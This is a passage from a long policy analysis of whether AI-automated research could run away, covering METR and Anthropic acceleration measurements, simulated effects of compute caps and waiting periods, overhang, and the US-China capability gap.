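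All of this evidence comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers may have found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and larger experiments each year, and some algorithms only work at scales that were previously out of reach. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson lower their best guess to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed. An agreement that capped chips would create similar conditions, so the lower range is more relevant to slowing AI progress. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold. At the bottom, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, the runaway takes less than a year and a half from a starting rate of 0.7.

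### Chips, training time and parallel work

Sceptics argue that a shortage of chips would stop the loop, because even a million AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and the tests take computing power that better software doesn't create. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each test needs. If a new method lets a laptop train a model that once needed a data centre, everyone with a laptop can experiment on models of that size. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers might also catch more mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

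These replies make it plausible that research would continue on a fixed stock of chips, but they don't show that it would accelerate. Workarounds take effort too, and Eth and Davidson accept that needing them could lower r substantially.

Training time also limits the pace, because the largest models need months of continuous training and a successor can't help with research until its training ends. Eth and Davidson think this would delay a runaway more than prevent it, because a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could allow a run that takes a third of the time and produces a system ten times larger. A required waiting period would also cause a delay, but companies couldn't use efficiency gains to shorten it.

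In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard models can't be right to assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. This objection applies even if chips are plentiful. A robot factory could hire every engineer alive and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to design, build and test one round of changes before they can start on the next. Adding a team also doesn't help if it makes the same discovery as another team.

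In AI research, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and more chips let a company run more experiments in parallel without shortening any of them. Researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell therefore adds a second input, *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once. The scarcer of the two inputs, researchers or parallelization technology, limits how fast research progresses.

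The outcome depends on how quickly the means of coordination improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds, and progress runs away when r is above 1. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the runaway still comes, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate once, and the rate then stays constant. In that case, slowing works as its supporters hope, because a slowdown factor of six makes every later step take six times as long.

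In Trammell's model, a historical estimate of r below 1 therefore still rules out a runaway on fixed chips, but an estimate above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen. Trammell also describes reasons why AI might do better than human teams. Copies of a model can share code and results instantly and don't need years of education, which could produce a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Each copy may also become a better researcher, so that progress depends less on the number of copies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when additional agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this, though the results could show whether to expect a jump or a steady rise.

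### What Anthropic has measured

By 2026, AI was doing enough research for companies to measure its effect directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before its coding agent launched in February 2025, and more than 80 percent by May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

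More code doesn't mean equally more research, and Anthropic itself thinks the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, estimated the gain from that figure by assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). In every standard economic model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

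In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Such answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also noted that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

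Experiments have become difficult for a different reason. In a METR study that compared developers' work with and without AI, more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those developers are likely to be the ones who gain most from AI. METR (2026) concluded in February that AI probably sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the study provided very little evidence of how much more.

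Anthropic's tests of its models show uneven progress. In one, the company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

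The models were weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other cases, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

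This matters for the feedback loop because the slowest remaining part of a process limits the speed of the whole, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI made 80 percent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go at most five times faster. Anthropic has already met such a limit, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The r model applies only after the last such human step is gone.

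### METR's assessment of the pace

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster than before. METR staff examined this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

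METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Other reasonable analyses put the recent pace at anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the lower number may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

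Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's released models, on their own, are consistent with one sudden step at the release of Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Outsiders therefore could not have seen the acceleration clearly from public information, and B, in the terms of Debs and Monteiro's theory, would have had to guess.

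Outsiders still have to take much of the case on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to keep it from other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to disclose that it relied on redacted evidence, and it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers are therefore least able to check the finding of no obvious bottleneck, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who fears a jump.

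### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms. Since computing power hasn't accelerated, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, work has to increase by the square of that speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold increase is needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

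This calculation supports both sides. A tenfold increase in research work is very large, and Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, warns that it could soon compound. But if doubling the pace takes ten times as much work, scarce computing power already absorbs most of the gain. It would also make runaway growth harder to reach. If AI multiplies only the work and not the chips, and progress depends on the square root of the work, r has to exceed about 2 before growth accelerates without limit. That threshold is at the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips, but their range already includes some allowance for scarce experiments, so the two corrections partly overlap.

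A week after METR's report, Davidson returned to the question in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which splits the loop into three links: better models do more research work, more work produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. It also refutes the strictest version of the computing-power objection, that faster work makes almost no difference unless computing power grows faster too. But computing power could still become the limit a little later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version. The third link looks slightly stronger than before.

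Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then feed on itself, and still finds either outcome plausible. Even if progress doesn't feed on itself, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

### A faster pace or a threshold crossed

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how fast progress is, which differs from the r = 1 threshold for whether the speed keeps increasing after AI has taken over all of the research. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might soon reach this point, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the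 company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

A doubled pace is compatible with any value of r. As AI takes over tasks, more work gets done and progress can speed up, even if the loop would fade once no human tasks were left. To tell whether progress would keep accelerating or fade, researchers would have to see whether successive doublings of software efficiency got shorter after automation was complete. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes only 11 percent less time than the last, and the pace rises by about 60 percent over four doublings. METR's estimates of a single year's change range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a difference of that size would fall within the uncertainty.

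Longer-running measurements look more like a new steady rate. METR also tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, down from about seven months previously. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

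The drop in doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is a real acceleration, but most of it seems to have come before 2026. Early that year, *METR Time Horizons* already put growth at about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a training method in which models learn by trial and error. By November, growth had neither slowed nor clearly sped up further. METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, and a time horizon is not the same as software efficiency. Still, growth stayed at a similar rate for ten months, whereas a runaway already under way would have kept speeding it up.

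The measurements therefore show that AI research has sped up, mostly because of AI, but not whether it will keep accelerating by itself. Slowing research by a factor of two would be enough to cancel the speedup METR has measured at Anthropic so far. The slowdown needed at the next stage depends on r and on how suddenly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, and no one has measured either well. How much governments could slow research by cutting computing power is a separate question.

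Forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on automation and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anthropic was more cautious in June. It thought the evidence pointed to AI doing much of the development work while people still choose research directions and judge the results. It considered a stall unlikely, and full recursive self-improvement plausible if current trends continue and AI also learns to produce original ideas.

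The difference between these forecasts could decide whether B keeps negotiating. Under the assumptions used earlier, B can still prefer peace if it puts the chance of a decisive leap by A in the next year at 44 percent or less. Its estimate would be well above that if it believed the naive extrapolation and expected only A to benefit, but could stay below 44 percent if it expected people to keep directing the research for several more years.

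## Simulations of slowing: how much time caps and waiting periods gain

Nobody can yet measure whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does all of it, so anyone choosing a restriction has to rely on simulations of its effect. By December 2026, companies and forecasters had proposed rules precise enough to simulate. Some would slow progress several-fold, while a six-week delay that Anthropic imposed on itself would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

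### The rules on offer

In the first essay on pacing, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on safety. On this view, the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about models that can do these things.

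Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, but Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer one unless its competitors do. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It will wait longer if its safety and security work still falls short by then.

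Companies improve a model continuously during training, so a waiting rule has to define when a new model begins. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that companies file a digital fingerprint of each saved version with an auditor. They could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. Companies could keep training the model during the wait.

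*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes limiting how companies use their chips instead. A company could use no more than a set share of its computing power, for example 15 percent, to make AI more capable. That share would include experiments, data generation, training runs and any internal use of AI that supports them. Work that improves both safety and capability would count in full. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64 percent and moves chips to serving customers, screening for misuse and safety research, while an auditor checks its records.

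Other proposals tie progress to safety. Amodei's legislation would let the government block a model that passes a capability threshold if safety and security have not improved to match. The think tank IFP suggests setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. A company that crossed one would get government incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing AI. IFP expects AI could still improve much faster under this rule than it does today.

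A threshold slows progress only when safety work is slower than capability work. If AI speeds up both equally, companies could pass each threshold almost as soon as they reach it. If safety work stalls, progress stops at the threshold. A rival could not predict from outside which of these would happen.

The idea of a fixed ceiling on AI intelligence gained support in the autumn. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that in October several speakers at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, said the world may want to limit how intelligent a system can become. They gave few details, and Newton points out that no company or country could impose such a limit alone. OpenAI's leaders then made their own proposals. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Jakub Pachocki's plan for shared limits measured by *perplexity*,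 which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits for superintelligence that would rise in steps, with safeguards before each one, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Perplexity is easy to measure, but it mainly reflects pretraining. Companies also make models more capable through reinforcement learning and better tools, which may not lower perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore leave much of AI progress unrestricted.

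### A tenfold cut in computing power

Caps on computing power have the best-developed theory. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automated coding and, later, superintelligence. In a modified version of the model, a company that loses 90 percent of its computing power for research and training takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

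A tenfold cut slows progress less than tenfold because better software makes up for some of the missing chips. The model measures capability by *effective compute*, E, which is the total computing power used in training so far, with each unit weighted by the efficiency of the software that used it. T is the computing power now used for training, and S is software efficiency. The slowdown factor, N, follows in five steps.

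1. Training adds T × S to effective compute each year, so capability grows at the rate TS/E.
2. Software efficiency grows at the rate R/Sᵇ, where R is research effort and b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.
3. The cut divides T by k and research effort by L. L is usually smaller than k, because a company with fewer chips can drop its least useful experiments first.
4. Capability growth at first falls by the full factor k, while software growth falls only by L. Software therefore pulls ahead of capability, and this speeds capability growth up again until both are N times slower than they would have been at the same level of capability. From step 1, the company's software must by then be k/N times as efficient as it would have been at that level.
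5. The company has also used up more of the easy ideas, which slows its software by a further factor of (k/N)ᵇ. So N = L(k/N)ᵇ.

Solving for N gives

N = (L kᵇ)^(1/(1+b)).

If ideas get harder to find extremely fast, b is very large and N approaches k, because software can't replace the missing chips. If ideas never get harder to find, b is zero and N equals L, so progress slows only as much as research effort does. With k = 10, L = 4 and b = 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. At any given capability, the restricted company's software is about 1.6 times as efficient as it would have been without the cut.

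In this set-up, b is the inverse of r, the returns to research, which determine whether progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The table shows how the effect of a tenfold cut, calculated with the formula, varies over Eth and Davidson's range for r.

| r (and b) | N if research effort falls 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (b = 0.5) | 3.4 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| 1 (b = 1) | 4.5 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
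| 0.5 (b = 2) | 5.8 | 7.4 | 9.3 |

The slowdown factor hardly depends on whether r is above or below 1, so a government could know roughly how much a cut would slow AI progress without knowing whether that progress was runaway or ordinary.

The fall in research effort matters more, and the evidence for it is weak. The AI Futures Project relied partly on a poll of AI researchers to estimate how much research depends on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, separately reaches a similar answer, calculating that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a rival of equal capability would do research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation holds for a tenfold cut in computing power, research effort falls by a factor of 3.3, and N is about 5.7 at b = 1.

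The sixfold figure compares a company with its full stock of chips to one with a tenth of that stock, with both stocks held fixed. In reality, an unrestricted company would keep buying chips, so the gap between the restricted and unrestricted cases would be larger.

A cut multiplies whatever time remains, so an earlier cut adds more time. A sixfold slowdown would add ten years if AI were two years from some dangerous level, but only 15 months if it were three months away. The slowdown is somewhat smaller for an early cut, with a median of about fivefold when the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, but the early cut still adds far more time.

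### How much research depends on chips

Chips matter much more in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which assumes that better algorithms come only from experiments on chips. Under this assumption, adding researchers, human or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only runaway. Computing power and time horizons (the length of tasks that AI can complete) had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Combined with the assumption, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

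The growth rates in this model depend on a continuing supply of new chips. If the stock of chips were frozen, algorithms would keep improving for a while and then progress would fade, whereas in the AI Futures model it could continue indefinitely at a slower pace. If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a freeze on chips would be enough to prevent a jump, and governments would not need a rule on how companies use AI in research.

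One test compared models of different sizes within each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that the algorithms stayed almost constant. Time horizons rose with training compute at nearly the same slope in both families, over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the assumed link between chips and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption that rules out a runaway, which concerns where better algorithms come from.

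They then replaced the historical trend in computing power with OpenAI's projection, which slows after about 2028. Under that projection, an AI able to complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. When they included human researchers as a second input, halving the growth of computing power still reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent.

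The recent acceleration at Anthropic counts against strict proportionality, because faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If time horizons keep doubling at the pace METR measured in November, public models will reach a time horizon of one working month, about 170 hours, in autumn 2027. Chips may still limit progress once companies have used up the gains from AI labour, but a 2025 forecast that omits those gains is now a poor guide to dates.

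Barnett (2025) raises the opposite concern in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The paper catalogs 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing power developers needed to find each one. The requirements for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, but Barnett doubts that caps on computing power alone would slow algorithmic progress much. If so, L in the formula would be close to 1. A tenfold cut in computing power would still slow progress about threefold at b = 1, because training the next model takes chips even when finding better methods does not.

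### What the proposed rules would gain

Most of the proposals under discussion are much weaker than a tenfold cut. The table gives the main estimates, which are all medians or rough central figures.

| Rule | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |
| 60 to 90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
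| 60 to 90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

Larsen and Dean made the estimate for the cap and call it rough. The figures for superintelligence come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the rest come from Lifland. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland shows that the calculation can be repeated but doesn't show that the model is right. The model's forecasts have also moved by far more than most of these delays. Its December 2025 version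 put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did. Such revisions probably change the estimated delays less than the forecast dates, because each revision shifts the forecasts both with and without restrictions.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down. On that forecast, a 60-day wait would delay it to the middle of that year, and the cap would delay it to early 2029. Only the cap would gain close to Amodei's "extra year or two". Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely not enough, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

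Waiting periods gain little time in these simulations because research continues during them. As Gould and Bostock explain, a company that can't yet use its newest model keeps working with the best one already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström made a more generous estimate by hand, assuming that six generations of models separate today's AI from a point of no return and that research stops during each 14-day wait. This gives a total delay of 84 days, more than twice the simulated 37. Lifland's figures are also somewhat generous, because they apply the wait to every small improvement to a model from January 2027.

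Postponing the training run gains even less time. Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods during the six weeks, and the later run can use them all. In the simulation, the company makes up about 94 percent of the lost time, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

If the cap makes a company reduce capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of its chips, a little over a fourfold cut, the formula implies that progress slows by a factor of about 3.2, assuming research depends on chips as in the worked example. Lifland and colleagues have suggested a stricter split, with at least 70 percent of computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, a nearly thirteenfold cut, and slow progress by a factor of about 7.7.

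But a percentage cap allows more computing as a company adds chips. Once the company has 4.3 times as many chips, 15 percent of them provide as much computing power as 64 percent of the original stock. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that computing power for frontier training runs grew four to five times a year. If a company's whole stock grew that fast, growth would undo the cap in about a year. Governments could prevent this by lowering the percentage over time or by setting a fixed limit instead. Lifland and colleagues propose that governments measure AI capabilities regularly and adjust the shares in response.

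Companies also have ways around a cap. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits on inputs fairly easy to game. For example, a company could label capabilities experiments as safety research, or train new models on conversations with customers. Larsen and Dean try to close these gaps by defining capabilities work broadly, but they accept that their definition has many edge cases.

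A restriction might, however, slow a company less than any simulation shows. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, a restricted company might advance about as fast as before. Restrictions would then burden companies less, but they would also do less to make a power shift more gradual.

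### A waiting period during a runaway

The simulated delays don't capture an effect of waiting periods that becomes large only when progress is extremely fast. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod", after the rods that limit a nuclear reaction. The growth model with r = 1.2 illustrates the comparison. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and at its present speed would match all previous research in two weeks. With no rule, the rate of progress in the model becomes infinite after 70 days.

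Under a 60-day wait, the company's AI researchers can't become more capable during the first 60 days. They work at a constant speed, so cumulative effort rises in a straight line to 5.3 times its starting level. Software becomes about seven times more efficient, compared with about 118,000 times without the rule. The table extends the calculation, assuming that each improvement becomes usable in research as soon as its wait ends.

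| Wait | Software gain after 60 days | Software gain after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118,000 times | Runaway on day 70 |
| 14 days | 31 times | More than a million times |
| 60 days | 7 times | 270 times |
| 9 months | 7 times | 23 times |

Any fixed wait prevents runaway growth in this model, because AI can't speed up the research that is improving it until the wait has passed. Waiting periods therefore do more than move the date, at least in principle, contrary to what some critics of slowing say. A wait has little effect at ordinary speeds but a very large effect just before a runaway.

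Two rivals would still struggle to renegotiate fast enough. A 270-fold gain in six months is about eight doublings, and even the nine-month wait allows four or five. If the rivals need six months to renegotiate after each doubling, no wait in the table is long enough. They would need a wait of several years, or a cap on chips in addition to a wait.

These numbers also depend on the assumption that only a better model can speed up research. A company could learn to run its old model with a tenth of the compute and then use ten times as many copies on the same chips. Amodei's wording applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it might not cover this. A rule meant to stop a runaway would need to cover the total amount of research done by AI as well as the age of the models doing it.

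### What builds up under a limit

Critics of slowing also warn of an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures this by how quickly leading companies could make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. A restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been without it.

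Anthropic's training delay meets both conditions on a small scale, since the run starts all at once and recovers most of the lost time. For the same reason, annawang rejects a version of the waiting period that would block further training. Better algorithms would accumulate during the wait, and companies would then use them all at once.

Under a cap on research itself, fewer ideas accumulate because companies run fewer experiments. In the tenfold example, the restricted company's software is only 1.6 times as efficient as it would otherwise be at the same capability. If the company got back the chips it had before, it would at first advance 1.6 times as fast as an unrestricted company at that level. That advantage would fade as the company ran into harder problems, and it would regain only about six weeks in total, if software on a full stock of chips improves tenfold a year.

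Chips matter more. Suppose the company's stock of chips quadruples while the cap is in force, and the cap then ends overnight. By the same formula, progress settles at about three times the speed it would have had at that level of capability without a cap. The next year's worth of progress then takes four months. If military power also shifts most during those months, the cap has made the dangerous period shorter and more abrupt.

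How many chips accumulate depends on who pays for them. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies keep earning money from customers, which makes the cap affordable and gives them reason to keep buying chips. These chips stay in the same data centres, where a company could return them to research within days. This makes it easier for A to attempt *breakout*, which means leaving or cheating on a limit and racing ahead before B can respond.

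A harsher restriction might have the opposite effect. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, which a pause would probably end. Only the slow improvement of chips would continue, and restarting would be difficult. This is a forum post without a model, and investors might return quickly if they expected the pause to be short. But the overhang argument usually leaves out the real possibility that the unused chips would never get built.

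Governments can limit the rebound by ending a restriction gradually. If a cap rises from 15 percent in small steps, the stored chips are released gradually too, while rivals watch and renegotiate. Leicht objects that a pause would leave the world in a worse position when AI progress resumes. This objection is strongest against a pause with a fixed end date. If the agreement suddenly collapsed, all the stored chips would still be released at once, so the danger of overhang depends largely on how likely the parties are to stay in the agreement.

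Better algorithms are harder to hold back than chips under a ceiling that lasts for many years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a system that now takes a national project would need a thousandth of the computing power in about five and a half years, though the uncertainty in their estimate allows anything from two years to ten. Research restrictions would slow this progress, but Barnett's findings suggest that much of it would continue on modest hardware. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and more states could break out.

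### Date, speed and level

The bargaining models require A's rise to be slower, not just later. For A's three-year rise to near-certain victory, Krainin's condition required a slowdown factor of four at a 4 percent discount rate and more than 16 at 1 percent. With the values in the worked example, a fourfold slowdown requires cutting chips nearly sixfold for all twelve years, and a slowdown of more than 16-fold requires cutting them more than 32-fold. These figures assume that military power follows capability smoothly and that total computing power doesn't grow.

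Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap falls a little short of the lower requirement even before a company adds chips. Lifland and colleagues' stricter shares meet the lower requirement but not the higher one. Either limit would slow the shift in power while it lasted, but a cap that ended after a year, before power had shifted much, would only delay it.

A short delay before training only moves the date back slightly. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days also barely slows progress at first, but it would limit how extreme a runaway could become. It is therefore more useful for guarding against the critics' scenario than for giving A and B more years to negotiate. Leicht would use limits on inputs, safety thresholds and direct speed limits in sequence, which seems sensible because each fails in different circumstances.

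In the same bargaining model, a ceiling on AI capability that kept A's chance of winning a war at or below 58 percent would make the speed of AI progress irrelevant to B's decision for as long as it held. But no benchmark measures that chance, and an AI model that is harmless in a chatbot can be decisive in hunting submarines. To be sure that A stayed within the limit, negotiators might have to set the ceiling well below the level at which AI becomes most valuable commercially, and A's companies would lose the most by accepting a ceiling that low.

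## The gap between rivals: who gains from a slowdown and when a lead is decisive

A slowdown changes how fast A's AI improves, but B also has to consider how far ahead the slowdown leaves A. Suppose, for illustration, that capability doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR measured for time horizons, and that B is nine months behind. A is then 2.5 doublings ahead, so its AI is about 5.7 times as capable as B's.

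If both states slow sixfold, AI capability doubles every 21.6 months. If B still reaches every level nine months after A, it is less than half a doubling behind, and A's AI is only 1.3 times as capable. But if B's delay also stretches sixfold, to 54 months, A's AI remains 5.7 times as capable.

| Who slows sixfold | How B makes progress | A's lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Either way | 5.7 times |
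| Both | Copies A nine months later | Falls to 1.3 times |
| Both | Does its own research | Stays at 5.7 times |
| Only A | Copies A nine months later | Falls to 1.3 times |
| Only A | Does its own research | Gone after 11 months, then B leads |

For the first nine months of a slowdown, B is still copying models that A built before it began. B therefore doesn't slow during that period, and it gains on A. An agreement that made both states slow down on the same day and stopped the copying would keep A's lead at 5.7 times. Whether a slowdown narrows the gap therefore depends partly on the terms the two states negotiate.

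A fixed delay also matters more as progress speeds up. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a nine-month lead meant a time horizon 2.4 times as long. In the growth model with r = 1.2, suppose B follows the same path as A nine months later. A's software is 64 times as efficient as B's when A is nine months from the runaway, and about 4,100 times as efficient when A is three months away. If everyone slows sixfold but B's delay stays at nine months, A's software is 2.5 and 11 times as efficient as B's when it reaches those same levels. The gap still grows without limit at the end, but B stays close for much longer. If B's delay also stretches sixfold, the slowdown doesn't narrow the gap at any level of A's software.

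### How far ahead the United States is

Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the leading American companies were six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and had roughly seven times as much computing capacity. Parrack puts the ratio of computing power at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one and estimates that this is worth a lead of one to two years. The three ratios are fairly close. If the estimate of one to two years is right, the six to nine months Wang gives would mean that Chinese companies are closer than their computing power alone would predict.

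Chinese companies have several ways to make up the difference. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented chips in data centres just outside China, and trained models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) describes Anthropic's complaint that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic competes with these rivals, so it has a commercial reason to make the complaint.

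Chinese companies also have strong researchers. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it probably the most capable Chinese model, and Moonshot compares it to the best American ones. *America First* cites one researcher's rough estimate of how much of such a model comes from Moonshot's own work and how much from borrowing. If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the point by Lifland and colleagues that an American slowdown would slow followers too, but nobody has measured the split precisely.

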